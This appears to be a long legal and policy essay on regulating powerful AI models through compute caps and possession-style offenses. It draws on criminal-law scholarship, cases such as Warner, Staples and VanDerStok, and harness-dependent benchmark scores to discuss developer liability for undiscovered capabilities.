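| Training compute | Yes, if they can see what the chips are doing | Better methods that get the same ability from less computation |
| Model weights | They can identify a file they know about | Copies anywhere else |
| Research ideas | Hardly at all | Almost everything |
| Capabilities | Only by testing a model that already exists | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |

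Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for controlling compute because advanced AI requires it and because large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking rules on AI in data centers appears possible within a few years of serious effort, but some of the schemes require installing new verification hardware.

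The general purpose criterion would be much less effective for AI. The quantity of a toxin is evidence of its purpose, because medical treatment doesn't require kilograms of it. One copy of a model's weights is as useful as a thousand for most purposes, so the number of copies is very weak evidence. A large quantity of chips is also weak evidence, because a company that wants to sell an ordinary chatbot to millions of people needs as many as a company with harmful plans. Almost any developer of a model that can find software flaws could justify it as protective.

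### A draft treaty on chips and training runs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to adapt the nuclear and chemical treaties to AI. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much more detailed. MIRI is a nonprofit whose leaders expect that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental work, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent this.

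It bans any training run above $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Some existing models exceed this limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing any run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations. Smaller runs need no permission.

The limit on hardware is 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centers, or the equivalent in other chips. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Each chip can perform roughly $2 \times 10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, the largest unmonitored cluster manages

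$$16 \times 2 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5 = 1.6 \times 10^{16}$$

operations a second. It would reach $10^{22}$ in about a week and $10^{24}$ in two years, which makes a secret run above the ban slow and inconvenient.

The draft therefore combines two of the legal forms. Private owners may keep their chips under a safe-keeping duty, while the ban applies to an act, training. Companies could keep running existing models. Since published weights can't be recalled, the draft bans further training of old models beyond $10^{23}$ operations.

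The draft favors limiting capabilities directly, but it limits training instead because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. It also assumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorization is trying to create superintelligence. This is stricter than the Biological Weapons Convention, where quantity is only part of the test. A developer of medical AI would need an exemption in advance to train above the limits.

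### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations to train today would take about $4 \times 10^{21}$ in five years. That is below the level that requires any permission, and sixteen H100s could complete the training in three days.

Their remedy is to restrict research on more powerful general AI and to check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. This part of their proposal also has the least support in the Biological Weapons Convention, which doesn't restrict research at all. Without research restrictions, though, the limits on compute would have to keep falling until they covered home computers.

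Critics also fear a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a rival plan by comparing registration and inspection of chip factories, buyers and data centers to ordinary food regulation. The comparison seems fair for chips but is much less convincing for rules on what scientists may study, which MIRI's draft includes.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's rival plan, is a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. Its supporters want to keep developing AI under controls, partly because more capable systems could help with safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems of that kind may be neither trustworthy nor able to solve the problem. The two camps agree more about verification. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the case for the rival plan gives estimates from people who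 favor a deal. They say that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare, and that monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new one.

Hidden clusters are the harder problem. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, which is still far above their limit of 16. An owner might also split a large cluster into many small ones, as the lawyer's essay on AGI bans predicts for compute caps. The draft tries to prevent this by counting chips together if they share a building or a fast enough network.

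A country could also openly quit the agreement and quickly start a forbidden training run, because the draft leaves the chips in existence. Rebuilding a dismantled chip industry, by comparison, might take a decade. The nuclear treaty has survived North Korea's departure and the arsenals of India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, but MIRI's draft rests on the belief that a single failure could be fatal. It therefore provides for sanctions and, if those don't work, action to disrupt a country's AI development, even if that country never signed. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

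## Is it fair to punish mere possession?

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a hobbyist who kept seventeen H100 chips in an undeclared garage would break the rules even if he used them only to forecast the weather. The treaty would bind governments, which would need domestic laws to enforce it, and those laws could send someone to prison for what he owns. Several scholars of criminal law think that punishing possession alone is usually unjust. They had guns, drugs and burglars' tools in mind, so it isn't obvious how much of their argument helps an AI developer.

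### Punishing a prediction

Andrew Ashworth, an Oxford criminal lawyer, made the best-known case against these offenses in 2011. His target was laws that punish possession because it might lead to serious harm later. Take a man who keeps his late grandfather's pistol in a drawer. The argument runs like this:

1. He has harmed nobody.
2. He may never harm anybody. A shooting would require a further decision, by him or by someone who takes the gun.
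3. Until then he can change course, for example by handing the pistol in.
4. So if a court convicts him, it does so on a prediction about what he or somebody else might do.

The law of attempt is narrower than the law of possession. Ferzan (2013), in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, quotes Ashworth's reasons for keeping it narrow: the crime may still not happen, people should have a chance to repent or lose their nerve, and a looser rule would give the police considerable power over individuals. Ashworth would convict someone of an attempt only if they came close to committing the crime and acted with a high degree of commitment. The man with the pistol is much further from a shooting than someone loading a gun outside his enemy's house, yet the prosecutor has less to prove against him.

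Ashworth's later lecture, *The Diffusion of Criminal Responsibility* (2017), sets out three principles: people are responsible for what they do and not for what they fail to stop others doing, an informed adult's free choice is his own responsibility, and nobody should be guilty without fault. He thinks many possession offenses based on risk satisfy none of them.

Punishing mere possession can be harsh, as British gun law shows. In 1977 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of Howells, who believed that his revolver, a modern copy, was an antique and so needed no certificate. Today an adult caught with a banned handgun normally faces at least five years in prison unless the court finds exceptional circumstances. The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, objects that a guilty plea can't bring the sentence below five years, although it can reduce the minimum for a third burglary.

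Ashworth accepts two kinds of possession offense: those that require proof that the possessor intended a further crime, and those that punish a failure to safeguard a dangerous object. Someone who leaves a loaded gun where children play has already done something wrong, so a court can find him at fault without predicting what he will do later.

Ferzan doubts that intent answers the whole objection. A man who buys a crowbar to burgle a house can still decide not to, so punishing him also rests on a prediction. She therefore separates stopping someone from punishing him. Once he has formed the plan and acted on it, he can hardly complain if the police take away the crowbar, but that doesn't settle whether he deserves prison. The distinction is useful for AI because a regulator could order a company to lock up or delete a model without accusing anybody of a crime.

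The best reply to Ashworth is that some dangerous things can kill without anyone making a further decision. A flask of anthrax can leak. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed people although, as far as anyone knows, nobody had decided to kill them. Someone who keeps a flask of anthrax at home puts his neighbors at risk now, whatever he plans to do with it.

The scale of the harm matters too. Suppose one in every 100,000 people who kept a certain germ would use it to kill 10,000 people. That is 0.1 expected deaths per owner. If one in every 100,000 pistol owners would kill one person, the figure is 0.00001. A legislature that tolerates the risk from pistols still has good reason to ban keeping the germ, particularly if the killer doesn't fear punishment.

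Simester (2014), reviewing Ashworth's later book in *Positive Obligations in Criminal Law by Andrew Ashworth*, endorses his view that public protection can't justify convicting blameless people. Protecting life matters more than almost anything, yet nobody proposes to convict people of murder without proof of a guilty mind. Where criminal law then deters too little, Simester would add civil and administrative remedies. This argument seems right for someone who doesn't know what is in the flask, but it is much less persuasive for someone who does, because he has chosen to expose his neighbors to a danger they never accepted.

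### Limits on offenses of risk

The philosopher Douglas Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), accepts that the state may punish some conduct merely because it is risky. He thinks that possessing burglars' tools should be a crime, and he suggests that illegally holding radioactive material may be harmful in itself. But he proposes five limits:

- The feared result must be something the state could punish if a person caused it on purpose. Laziness isn't a crime, so the state can't ban a drug because it makes people lazy.
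- The offender must be highly culpable with respect to that result. Knowing that he has the thing isn't enough.
- The conduct must really make the harm more likely.
- It must be close enough to the harm. Husak would let the state punish drunk driving but not getting drunk in a bar, since many drinkers take a taxi home.
- More tentatively, a person who abandons the dangerous course in time should escape liability. So should someone who picks up an illegal weapon to give it to the police.

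A law against holding a model that can help someone start an epidemic easily passes the first test. For the third, a legislature would need to know how often holders misuse their models or let others steal them. Husak points out that we can learn little about whether drugs cause crime from the share of criminals who use drugs, and that the share of drug users who commit crimes is more relevant. Likewise, if most hackers used AI, that wouldn't show that most people who hold a capable model are dangerous.

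Culpability is the hardest test for a capability line to meet. A company that trains a model to find and repair software flaws does not intend for anyone to attack a hospital. Husak leaves open whether something less than purpose, such as recklessness, could be enough. If recklessness is enough, it would be fair to punish a company that knew its servers were badly protected and did nothing, but not a careful company with the same model.

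Critics doubt that such limits restrain legislatures much. *Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship* argues that new British offenses of terrorism and money laundering are compatible with Husak's wider theory of criminal law. In *Douglas Husak, Overcriminalization*, a review of Husak's 2008 book, the legal philosopher John Gardner prefers to ask how much harm a law prevents, even if the banned act does none. He also requires that the law actually prevent that harm, and that its drawbacks be proportionate. On that view, a possession ban could be legitimate, but not if it merely drove dangerous AI work underground, however good the intentions behind it.

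Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch focus on harms that depend on someone's later choice. In their 2011 book, which Ferzan reviews, they argue that the case for a ban is stronger when the harm is graver and likelier, and weaker when the conduct is more valuable and the loss of liberty greater. They also require a reason to hold the first person responsible for what the second one does. The first person may have urged or advised someone to commit a crime, or supplied a thing whose core function is to do harm, such as a military flamethrower but not a car. In borderline cases, they would require proof that the supplier intended a criminal use.

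Simester and von Hirsch object that banning possession because the possessor himself might choose to do harm treats him like a child who can't resist temptation.

By their test, a general-purpose model resembles the car, and a model trained only to write ransomware resembles the flamethrower. But the test depends mostly on a thing's main purpose and gives little weight to how bad its worst use is. A model might have a thousand good uses and one that could kill a city's population. *Indirect Crimes* partly corrects for this by arguing that what other people may do has at least some bearing on what we ought to do. But it warns that punishing people on this basis makes their freedom to do valuable things depend on whether others behave badly. A hospital could make this complaint if it lost a security tool because criminals wanted the same tool.

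### Possession as a policing tool

Vagrancy laws once let American police arrest people who looked idle or out of place. Dubber (2001), in *Policing Possession*, argues that possession offenses now serve the same purpose, with longer sentences and less resistance from the courts. These offenses are easy to detect and prove. New York had 153 of them when he wrote, and in 1998 they accounted for more than 100,000 arrests and one in five of the state's prison and jail sentences.

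Dubber also recalls Charles Apprendi, who fired several shots into the home of a Black family in New Jersey. The state sentenced him on three counts of possession. Defenders of possession offenses could also cite this case, since the charges let prosecutors punish a man who had plainly done something terrible. But such charges are just as convenient to use against someone an officer simply dislikes.

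How far this criticism extends depends on what the law bans. Millions of people own guns or drugs, and officers find them by searching pockets and cars. A ban on keeping anthrax gives police no plausible excuse to search a teenager on the street. Dubber complains that the system resembles the regulation of hazardous waste more than the punishment of persons. That objection is serious when the law treats a person as the hazard, but it doesn't apply when the hazard is a flask of anthrax or an AI model and the holder is a company.

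### Two safe-keeping regimes

In 1995 an Ohio microbiologist named Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail. Possessing them was not a federal crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the false statements in his order. Congress tightened the rules on transfers the next year and, after the anthrax letters of 2001, extended them to possession. The resulting select agent program covers dozens of dangerous germs and toxins. British firearm certificates, which mostly cover rifles, also regulate possession, but of an object that far more people own.

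| | US select agent program | British firearm certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Who may hold | A registered laboratory, through staff who have passed an FBI background check | A person whom the police consider fit, who has a good reason such as target shooting or deer control and poses no danger to the public |
| Conditions | Written security and safety plans, a responsible official, training, inventories and inspections | Secure storage, a limit on ammunition, and a duty to report theft or loss |
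| Breach | Knowingly holding an agent without registration, giving it to an unregistered person, or failing to guard, record or report | Holding a gun without a certificate, exceeding its terms, or breaking a condition |

The American crime of unregistered possession requires knowledge, but Howells committed the British one even though he had made an honest mistake. Most failures to follow the American safety rules lead to civil penalties or the loss of permission to work, which make sense whether or not anyone intended to kill. Texas A&M University, for instance, had to suspend its select agent research in 2007 after failing to report a worker's infection promptly, and it paid $1 million the next year.

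Licensing depends on officials judging applicants well and on license holders being trustworthy. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters, which killed five people, came from a US Army scientist with lawful access to anthrax, though he died before any trial. In Plymouth in 2021, a man shot five people dead a few weeks after police returned the shotgun and certificate they had taken from him because of an assault. AI companies would have the same weakness, because background checks don't catch every dangerous employee.

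### An AI developer as the possessor

Suppose a legislature made it a crime to possess, without a license, a model that can break into hospital networks, and a large company trained one. The company couldn't use Howells's excuse. It has lawyers, chose what to build and spent a fortune on building it, so it should know about the law. It still might not know what the model can do, if the model has an ability that no test has revealed.

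The complaint about autonomy is also much weaker for companies, because the state doesn't insult a company by doubting its self-control the way it insults a person. Ashworth allows that different considerations may apply to offenses that only companies can commit. It would still be unfair to imprison a junior engineer because her employer held a prohibited model, but a legislature can avoid this by fining the company and reserving prison for executives who knowingly defy an order.

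A regulator would be dealing with a few known companies, so the police would not need to search people. The licensing agency would still have some discretion, which it might use to favor established firms or punish a company whose chief executive had criticized the government. Precise conditions and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, which would be greater under a vague test of fitness like the British one.

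The prediction is also different. A regulator only has to believe that a thief might copy the weights, that a customer might misuse the model or that the model might act on its own, not that the company will attack a hospital. Those risks are reasons for a duty to guard the model, and Ashworth accepts possession offenses based on that kind of duty. In their safety frameworks, some developers already promise stronger security for more capable models.

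The remaining objection is the burden on people who would do good with the model. Apart from the economic cost, it seems unfair to deny a small hospital a tool that a large one can afford to license. The burden would also fall on researchers. Dias and colleagues found in 2010 that American research on anthrax and Ebola grew after the 2002 rules but cost roughly two to five times as much per published paper. The select agent program reduces its burden by exempting small amounts of toxin, including up to one milligram of botulinum toxin per lead researcher. A similar exemption wouldn't work for a model, because a single copy is enough to do harm.

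For open-weight developers, a safe-keeping duty amounts to a ban on publication, because they can't guard a model and also let anyone download it. Such a ban may be justified for a model that could help start an epidemic, but the legislature should defend it as a ban rather than present it as a modest rule about storage.

The people who download such models have the strongest case against being punished for possession. Suppose 200,000 of them lawfully obtain a model, and a year later testers discover that it crosses a capability line. If possession were a crime, all 200,000 could become offenders without having done anything new, and police would have a reason to search their laptops. When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, owners had time to hand them in and received compensation. People can delete a model just as easily, but police can't confirm that they didn't keep a copy. Putting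 the duty on the developer before publication would be fairer and probably more effective.

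## Knowing possession and capabilities nobody has yet found

The people who downloaded that model didn't know what it could do, and for the first year neither did its developer. Courts have dealt with ignorant possessors since at least 1846, when an English tobacco dealer became liable to a £200 fine for possessing adulterated tobacco he had bought as genuine. Later judges have mostly required some guilty knowledge before sending anyone to prison, but they disagree about how much.

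Possession means control of a thing plus some knowledge of it. Many offenses require only this, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove a further element such as an intent to distribute. Clough, in *Possession of "Extreme" Pornography*, uses the usual name for these offenses, "simple possession". Under such a law, a defendant's guilt often depends entirely on what he knew.

### Control from a distance

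A man with a gun in his pocket has actual possession of it. If he keeps the gun in a storage unit across town, he has constructive possession, which means he has the power to control it and intends to use that power. Knowledge alone isn't enough for possession. A barrister pointed out in the House of Lords case *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968) that a man may know what is in his neighbor's house without possessing any of it.

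A developer that rents servers from a cloud company has constructive possession of its model, because it can copy or delete the weights from anywhere. Its customers can't do either, so they don't possess the model. The cloud company has the disks in its building, but if the developer has encrypted the weights, the company resembles a warehouse storing a sealed package. Lord Wilberforce, one of the judges in Warner's case, thought a warehouse keeper with no right to open a package doesn't possess what is in it.

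### A parcel of scent

In November 1966 a police officer stopped Reginald Warner's van and found one case of scent bottles and another holding 20,000 amphetamine tablets. Warner used to collect scent from a man called Bill at a café. That day the café's owner told him there was a parcel from Bill under the counter, and Warner found two. He said he assumed both contained scent. The trial judge told the jury that Warner was guilty if he controlled the box of tablets, and that his ignorance could only reduce the sentence. He got two years in prison.

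The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by three votes to two that the judge had misdirected the jury. It upheld the conviction anyway because it thought any properly directed jury would have convicted on the evidence.

Lord Guest, who dissented, would have held that anyone who knows he has a parcel possesses whatever is in it. He argued that any other rule helps the dealer who hides drugs in a package, while an innocent person who carries them openly goes to prison.

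Lord Pearce took the middle position that the holder must know he has the thing but needn't know its qualities. If he reasonably believes his tablets are aspirin and they turn out to be heroin, he possesses heroin. He has a defense if he believed the parcel held something wholly different in kind, such as scent, but he loses it if he had a chance to open the parcel and didn't. Lord Wilberforce likewise told juries to consider the holder's "means of knowledge" as well as his knowledge.

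An AI developer always knows that it has the model, which is the parcel in this analogy, because training a large model is deliberate. Lord Guest's rule would therefore make it answerable for everything the model can do. Under Lord Pearce's rule, the outcome depends on whether being unaware of an ability is a mistake about quality or about kind. A company that trains a model to write software and later learns that it can break into networks is like the man with the aspirin, whose mistake was about quality. The company would have a better excuse if it had trained the model to forecast the weather and then learned that it could design pathogens. The developer of a general-purpose model would struggle to make that excuse, because it sells the model as able to help with almost anything.

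The duty to look inside is harder to apply to AI models. Anyone can open a parcel in a minute and see what it holds, but testing a model can take months and still miss an ability. A court that used Lord Pearce's rule would have to decide how much testing by the developer was enough.

Lord Pearce wished that Parliament would let people who possessed drugs avoid conviction by proving they didn't know what they had. Parliament created a defense along those lines in 1971. Britain's offense of possessing certain AI image generators has a similar defense and an exemption for authorized testing.

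### Rifles, grenades and visas

American judges have required proof of more knowledge when the prohibition covers a kind of item that ordinary people own. Under federal law, possessing an unregistered machine gun carries up to ten years in prison. Agents who searched the home of a man named Staples found an AR-15, a rifle that normally fires one shot per trigger pull. Someone had filed away the metal stop that prevents automatic fire and fitted parts from a military M-16. The rifle fired automatically when the agents tested it. Staples testified that it had never done so for him and that it barely worked even as an ordinary rifle.

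In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the prosecutor had to prove Staples knew of the features that made his rifle a machine gun. The trial court had told the jury that it was enough for him to know he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated. Justice Thomas wrote that about half of American homes contained a gun and that nearly any semiautomatic can become automatic, sometimes through wear alone. Without a knowledge requirement, someone who inherited a rifle and left it in the attic could go to prison. Two dissenting justices would have accepted proof that the owner knew the gun was dangerous enough to suggest regulation.

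The Court compared rifles with hand grenades. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), it had ruled that a man who knew he had grenades could be guilty even if he didn't know they were unregistered, since hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that keeping grenades is a crime. The prosecutor's burden was lower than in Staples's case, but some burden remained because the ruling assumed that Freed knew they were grenades.

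Federal law forbids people who are in the country unlawfully to possess guns. Hamid Rehaif came to Florida on a student visa, lost the right to stay after his university dismissed him, and later fired two guns at a shooting range. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the prosecutor had to prove Rehaif knew he was in the country unlawfully, because only his immigration status made his possession of the guns a crime.

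The law in the earlier example bans holding an unlicensed model that can break into hospital networks. Under *Staples*, the prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant knew the model could do this. Whether the prosecutor would also have to prove that the defendant knew he had no license depends on which precedent the judge followed. A researcher whose university let its license lapse without telling her would cite *Rehaif*. A prosecutor would cite *Freed* against a company that had spent a billion dollars training a model and surely knew that governments regulate such things.

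These rulings don't help a prosecutor much if nobody had discovered the model's capability. The Supreme Court was confident that knowledge would rarely be hard to prove in machine-gun cases, because an owner who fires an automatic weapon immediately learns what it is. But a developer can run a model for a year, through millions of ordinary requests, without learning that it can break into a hospital's computers when someone gives it the right tools.

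### Choosing not to look

If guilt requires knowledge, a suspicious person has a reason not to find out. Courts have an answer to this, which they call willful blindness. The standard American definition comes from a patent dispute about deep fryers, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company copied a rival's fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied anything. The Supreme Court, borrowing from criminal law, held that a person counts as knowing a fact if he

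1. believes there is a high probability that the fact exists, and
2. takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

Suppose engineers report that a model came close to completing an intrusion test, and their managers cancel the follow-up so that there will be no record of a success. That company meets both conditions for willful blindness. A company that never tests because testing is expensive probably meets neither. It may be careless or even reckless, but the Court distinguished both from willful blindness.

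A weak test is the harder case. A company could test its model without tools, get a low score and sincerely believe it. To prove willful blindness, a prosecutor would need something like an email in which an executive says he expects a better test to find more. Under Lord Pearce's stricter rule, a man who merely suspects something is wrong with a parcel accepts its contents if he doesn't check immediately.

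### When parts count as the weapon

Staples's rifle could already fire automatically when the agents found it. Many abilities of AI models appear only after somebody does some work, which makes a model more like a kit of gun parts. The US Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun dealers to get licenses, run background checks and mark guns with serial numbers. It covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. Companies began selling kits that buyers could assemble at home into guns without serial numbers, and many sellers said the Act didn't apply to them. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

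The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) extended its rules to some of these kits in 2022. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued, arguing that no kit could be a weapon. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

The justices used a kit called "Buy Build Shoot" as their example. An ATF tester who had never seen one before made a working pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and public YouTube videos. Justice Gorsuch compared it to a starter gun, which the Act expressly calls a weapon even though it fires only blanks until somebody spends up to an hour converting it. He also appealed to ordinary speech, in which people call a flat-pack table a table before they assemble it.

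Not every kit qualifies. The ATF considers how much time, expertise and equipment the buyer would need, how easy the work is and whether he can get any missing parts. The Court declined to say how much work would disqualify a kit. It compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand. At some point it stops being a heap, but nobody can say which grain made the difference.

Eliciting a capability from an AI model is like converting a kit into a working gun, and the ATF's factors apply to it quite well. If a stranger can get the model to break into computer systems after an afternoon's work with a free program and a published guide, the model is close to a "Buy Build Shoot" kit. If that takes a team of specialists six months of further training on a large cluster, the model is closer to a pile of logs that might one day become a table. A regulator has to limit how much effort counts,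 because with enough further training almost any large model could learn almost anything.

The other half of the ruling is a weaker analogy. The Court relied on the kit's obvious purpose, which was reflected in its name. An ability that nobody has found has no obvious purpose, and the developer may have wanted only a good programming assistant. *VanDerStok* is therefore more useful for measuring how close a model is to a dangerous ability than for deciding whether its developer should have known about that ability.

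Justice Kavanaugh worried that honest sellers might not know which kits the Act covers, but he took some comfort that most of its penalties apply only to people who know they are breaking the law. Justice Sotomayor replied that a manufacturer in doubt can send its product to the ATF for a decision. An AI regulator could offer the same service, but its decisions could go out of date because a model may become much more capable when somebody releases a better tool. A pistol kit that takes 21 minutes to build this year will take about as long next year.

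### Two scores for one model

On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a harness called the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes a model the task, carries out its moves and manages what it remembers. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work.

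The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Suppose the games had been tests of breaking into networks, and a law had set the capability line at 80%. The same weights scored 62.7% in one run and 99.9% in the other. By the ATF's factors, OpenAI would probably have a forbidden model, because moving from the lower score to the higher one took no new training and saved money. On this view, a developer "has" whatever its model can do after an easy conversion, and the lower score is that of a model only partly assembled.

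ARC Prize had already faced this problem with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of keeping the model's reasoning and condensing old context. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and 38.3% with the two settings. The second score is nearly five times the first, so OpenAI's "tripled" presumably uses a different baseline.

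OpenAI had a commercial interest in the higher number, but François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted its method. He said general-purpose settings available to every customer are fair, while a harness built for the benchmark is not. His distinction resembles the Supreme Court's attention to common tools. But it is meant to keep a contest fair, and a safety regulator should be less generous to the developer. If criminals can download a harness built for breaking into hospital computer systems, the regulator should count what the model can do with it.

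Such harnesses may raise scores a great deal. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, when the model's official score was 30.16%. Strands Agents makes the harness, and it may not have used the same games as the official evaluation. Puzzle games are also a poor guide to how large the gap would be for network intrusion or biology. But the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol show that a first evaluation can be several times too low even when the developer would have liked a higher score.

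*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, cites the 99.9% score. If a score above 80% were a crime, the company would have a strong reason to cite the 62.7% score instead.

### Three rules for what nobody has found

A legislature could make developers liable only for capabilities they know about, as *Staples* suggests. It could also make them liable for capabilities that a reasonable test would have found, which is roughly the position Lord Pearce and Lord Wilberforce took. Or it could follow Lord Guest and make developers liable for everything their models can do.

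An invented example shows how each rule affects testing. There is a 10% chance that a new model can break into hospital networks. The standard test costs $2 million and detects the ability in 80% of models that have it. A developer that finds the ability spends $50 million to remove it or lock the model up, and avoids any fine. If the developer doesn't find it, there is a 50% chance that outsiders will, and the fine is then $200 million if the rule makes the developer liable.

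| Liability covers | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Known capabilities | $0 | $6 million |
| Capabilities a reasonable test would have found | $8 million | $6 million |
| All capabilities | $10 million | $8 million |

Under the known-capabilities rule, a developer that tests pays $2 million for the test and has an 8% chance of having to spend another $50 million, so the expected cost of testing is $6 million. Skipping the test costs nothing, so a developer that cares only about money won't test. The doctrine of willful blindness doesn't change this unless the developer already suspects that the model has the capability.

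Both of the stricter rules make testing the cheaper choice, but only liability for all capabilities can give the developer a financial reason to go beyond the standard test. Suppose an extra test costs $300,000 and would catch half of the cases that the standard one misses. Including repairs, it adds $800,000 to the developer's expected costs. If the developer is liable for all capabilities, the extra test also avoids $1 million in expected fines, so it is worth running. Under the reasonable-test rule, there are no fines left to avoid, so the developer stops at the standard test. This difference matters a good deal when testing methods improve as quickly as they did between July and September 2026.

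Liability for all capabilities is somewhat unfair, because a developer that does everything anyone could reasonably ask still expects to pay $2 million in fines. This may be tolerable if the penalty is money. The Supreme Court noted that early offenses requiring no guilty mind nearly always carried small fines or short jail terms, and it thought severe punishment would be incongruous for such offenses. Imprisoning an engineer for a capability that nobody knew how to find would be very hard to defend.

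It can also backfire. The table assumes that a developer can escape the fine by fixing the problem. If the offense is complete as soon as training ends, a test that finds the ability only produces evidence against the developer. If regulators can read the test records, the developer would expect to pay $20 million if it tests, not counting repairs, and $10 million if it doesn't. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, argued similarly in 1994 that a company held liable for its employees' crimes, however hard it tries to prevent them, may investigate less because investigations expose crimes that outsiders would have missed.

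A grace period would solve most of this problem. The *Model Penal Code* gives a possessor time to get rid of a prohibited item, and Lord Pearce would acquit a man who opens a parcel, finds drugs and promptly disposes of them. An AI law could give a developer thirty days to report a dangerous ability and secure the model. This would work for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights are already public.

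The reasonable-test rule looks like the natural compromise, but someone has to decide which tests are reasonable. In early July 2026, a developer could have defended testing with the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, but by the end of the month that would have looked like a poor choice. Jurors who know an ability exists will tend to think anyone could have found it. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the required tests in advance, specifying the tools and effort, and by requiring new tests when better tools become widely available.

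It seems better still to separate the duty to test from the crime. Only people who know of a forbidden capability, or are willfully blind to it, and keep the model anyway would face prison. A developer that skips the required tests would pay a fine whether or not its model turns out to be dangerous. In the example, if the fine were certain, any amount above $6 million would make testing the cheaper choice, even when liability covers only known capabilities. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

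People who only download a model can't do much of this testing, and most wouldn't know what to look for. They are like someone who has inherited a rifle, and the case for requiring proof of what they knew is at least as strong as it was for Staples.

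## Possession with intent, and how intent differs from disposition

To convict someone of possession with intent, a prosecutor has to prove that they knew what the item does and planned to commit a crime with it. A person can know what a rifle does and have no plan to shoot anybody. Requiring proof of a plan lets a legislature leave cricket bats, kitchen knives and network scanners on sale while punishing the few people who keep them for use in a crime.

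### Made, adapted or carried to injure

In England and Wales, the *Prevention of Crime Act 1953* makes it a crime to carry an offensive weapon in public without lawful authority or a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is four years. An article counts as an offensive weapon if it was made to cause injury, if it was adapted to do so, or if the person carrying it intends to injure someone with it. *Offensive weapons* (Ormerod and Laird, 2021) gives examples of each, such as a knuckle-duster, a chair leg studded with nails and a cricket bat.

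The prosecutor only has to prove that the defendant had the knuckle-duster in public. The defendant must then prove a reasonable excuse, which can be difficult. When a plumber said he used his butterfly knife to cut aluminum, the court said that an innocent purpose isn't the same as a reasonable excuse.

If the defendant was carrying a cricket bat, the prosecutor has to prove that he meant to hurt somebody with it. Recklessness isn't enough, and a plan only to frighten people almost never is, but a conditional plan to hurt someone is enough. A man who sets out from Berkshire with a kitchen knife, meaning to stab someone in Cornwall if the occasion arises, commits the offense on the way there. He may commit no offense on the way home if he no longer expects to use the knife.

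The person must also have the intent before a fight starts. A carpenter who pulled a hammer from his tool bag during a fight and struck a man with it wasn't guilty under the 1953 Act, because he had been carrying the hammer for work; the law of assault already covers the blow.

An object's design can replace proof of intent for weapons, but Parliament made it only evidence of intent for burglars' tools. Under section 25 of the Theft Act 1968, *Going equipped for stealing, etc*, a person who is away from home with any article for use in burglary or theft can get up to three years in prison. If somebody made or adapted the article for burglary, that is evidence of the carrier's purpose, but a jury can still believe an innocent explanation.

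A legislature could ban a model trained only to write ransomware without requiring proof of each holder's intent. Britain already bans AI models optimized to produce child sexual abuse images. The case for requiring such proof is much stronger for a general-purpose model.

### The British offense of 2026

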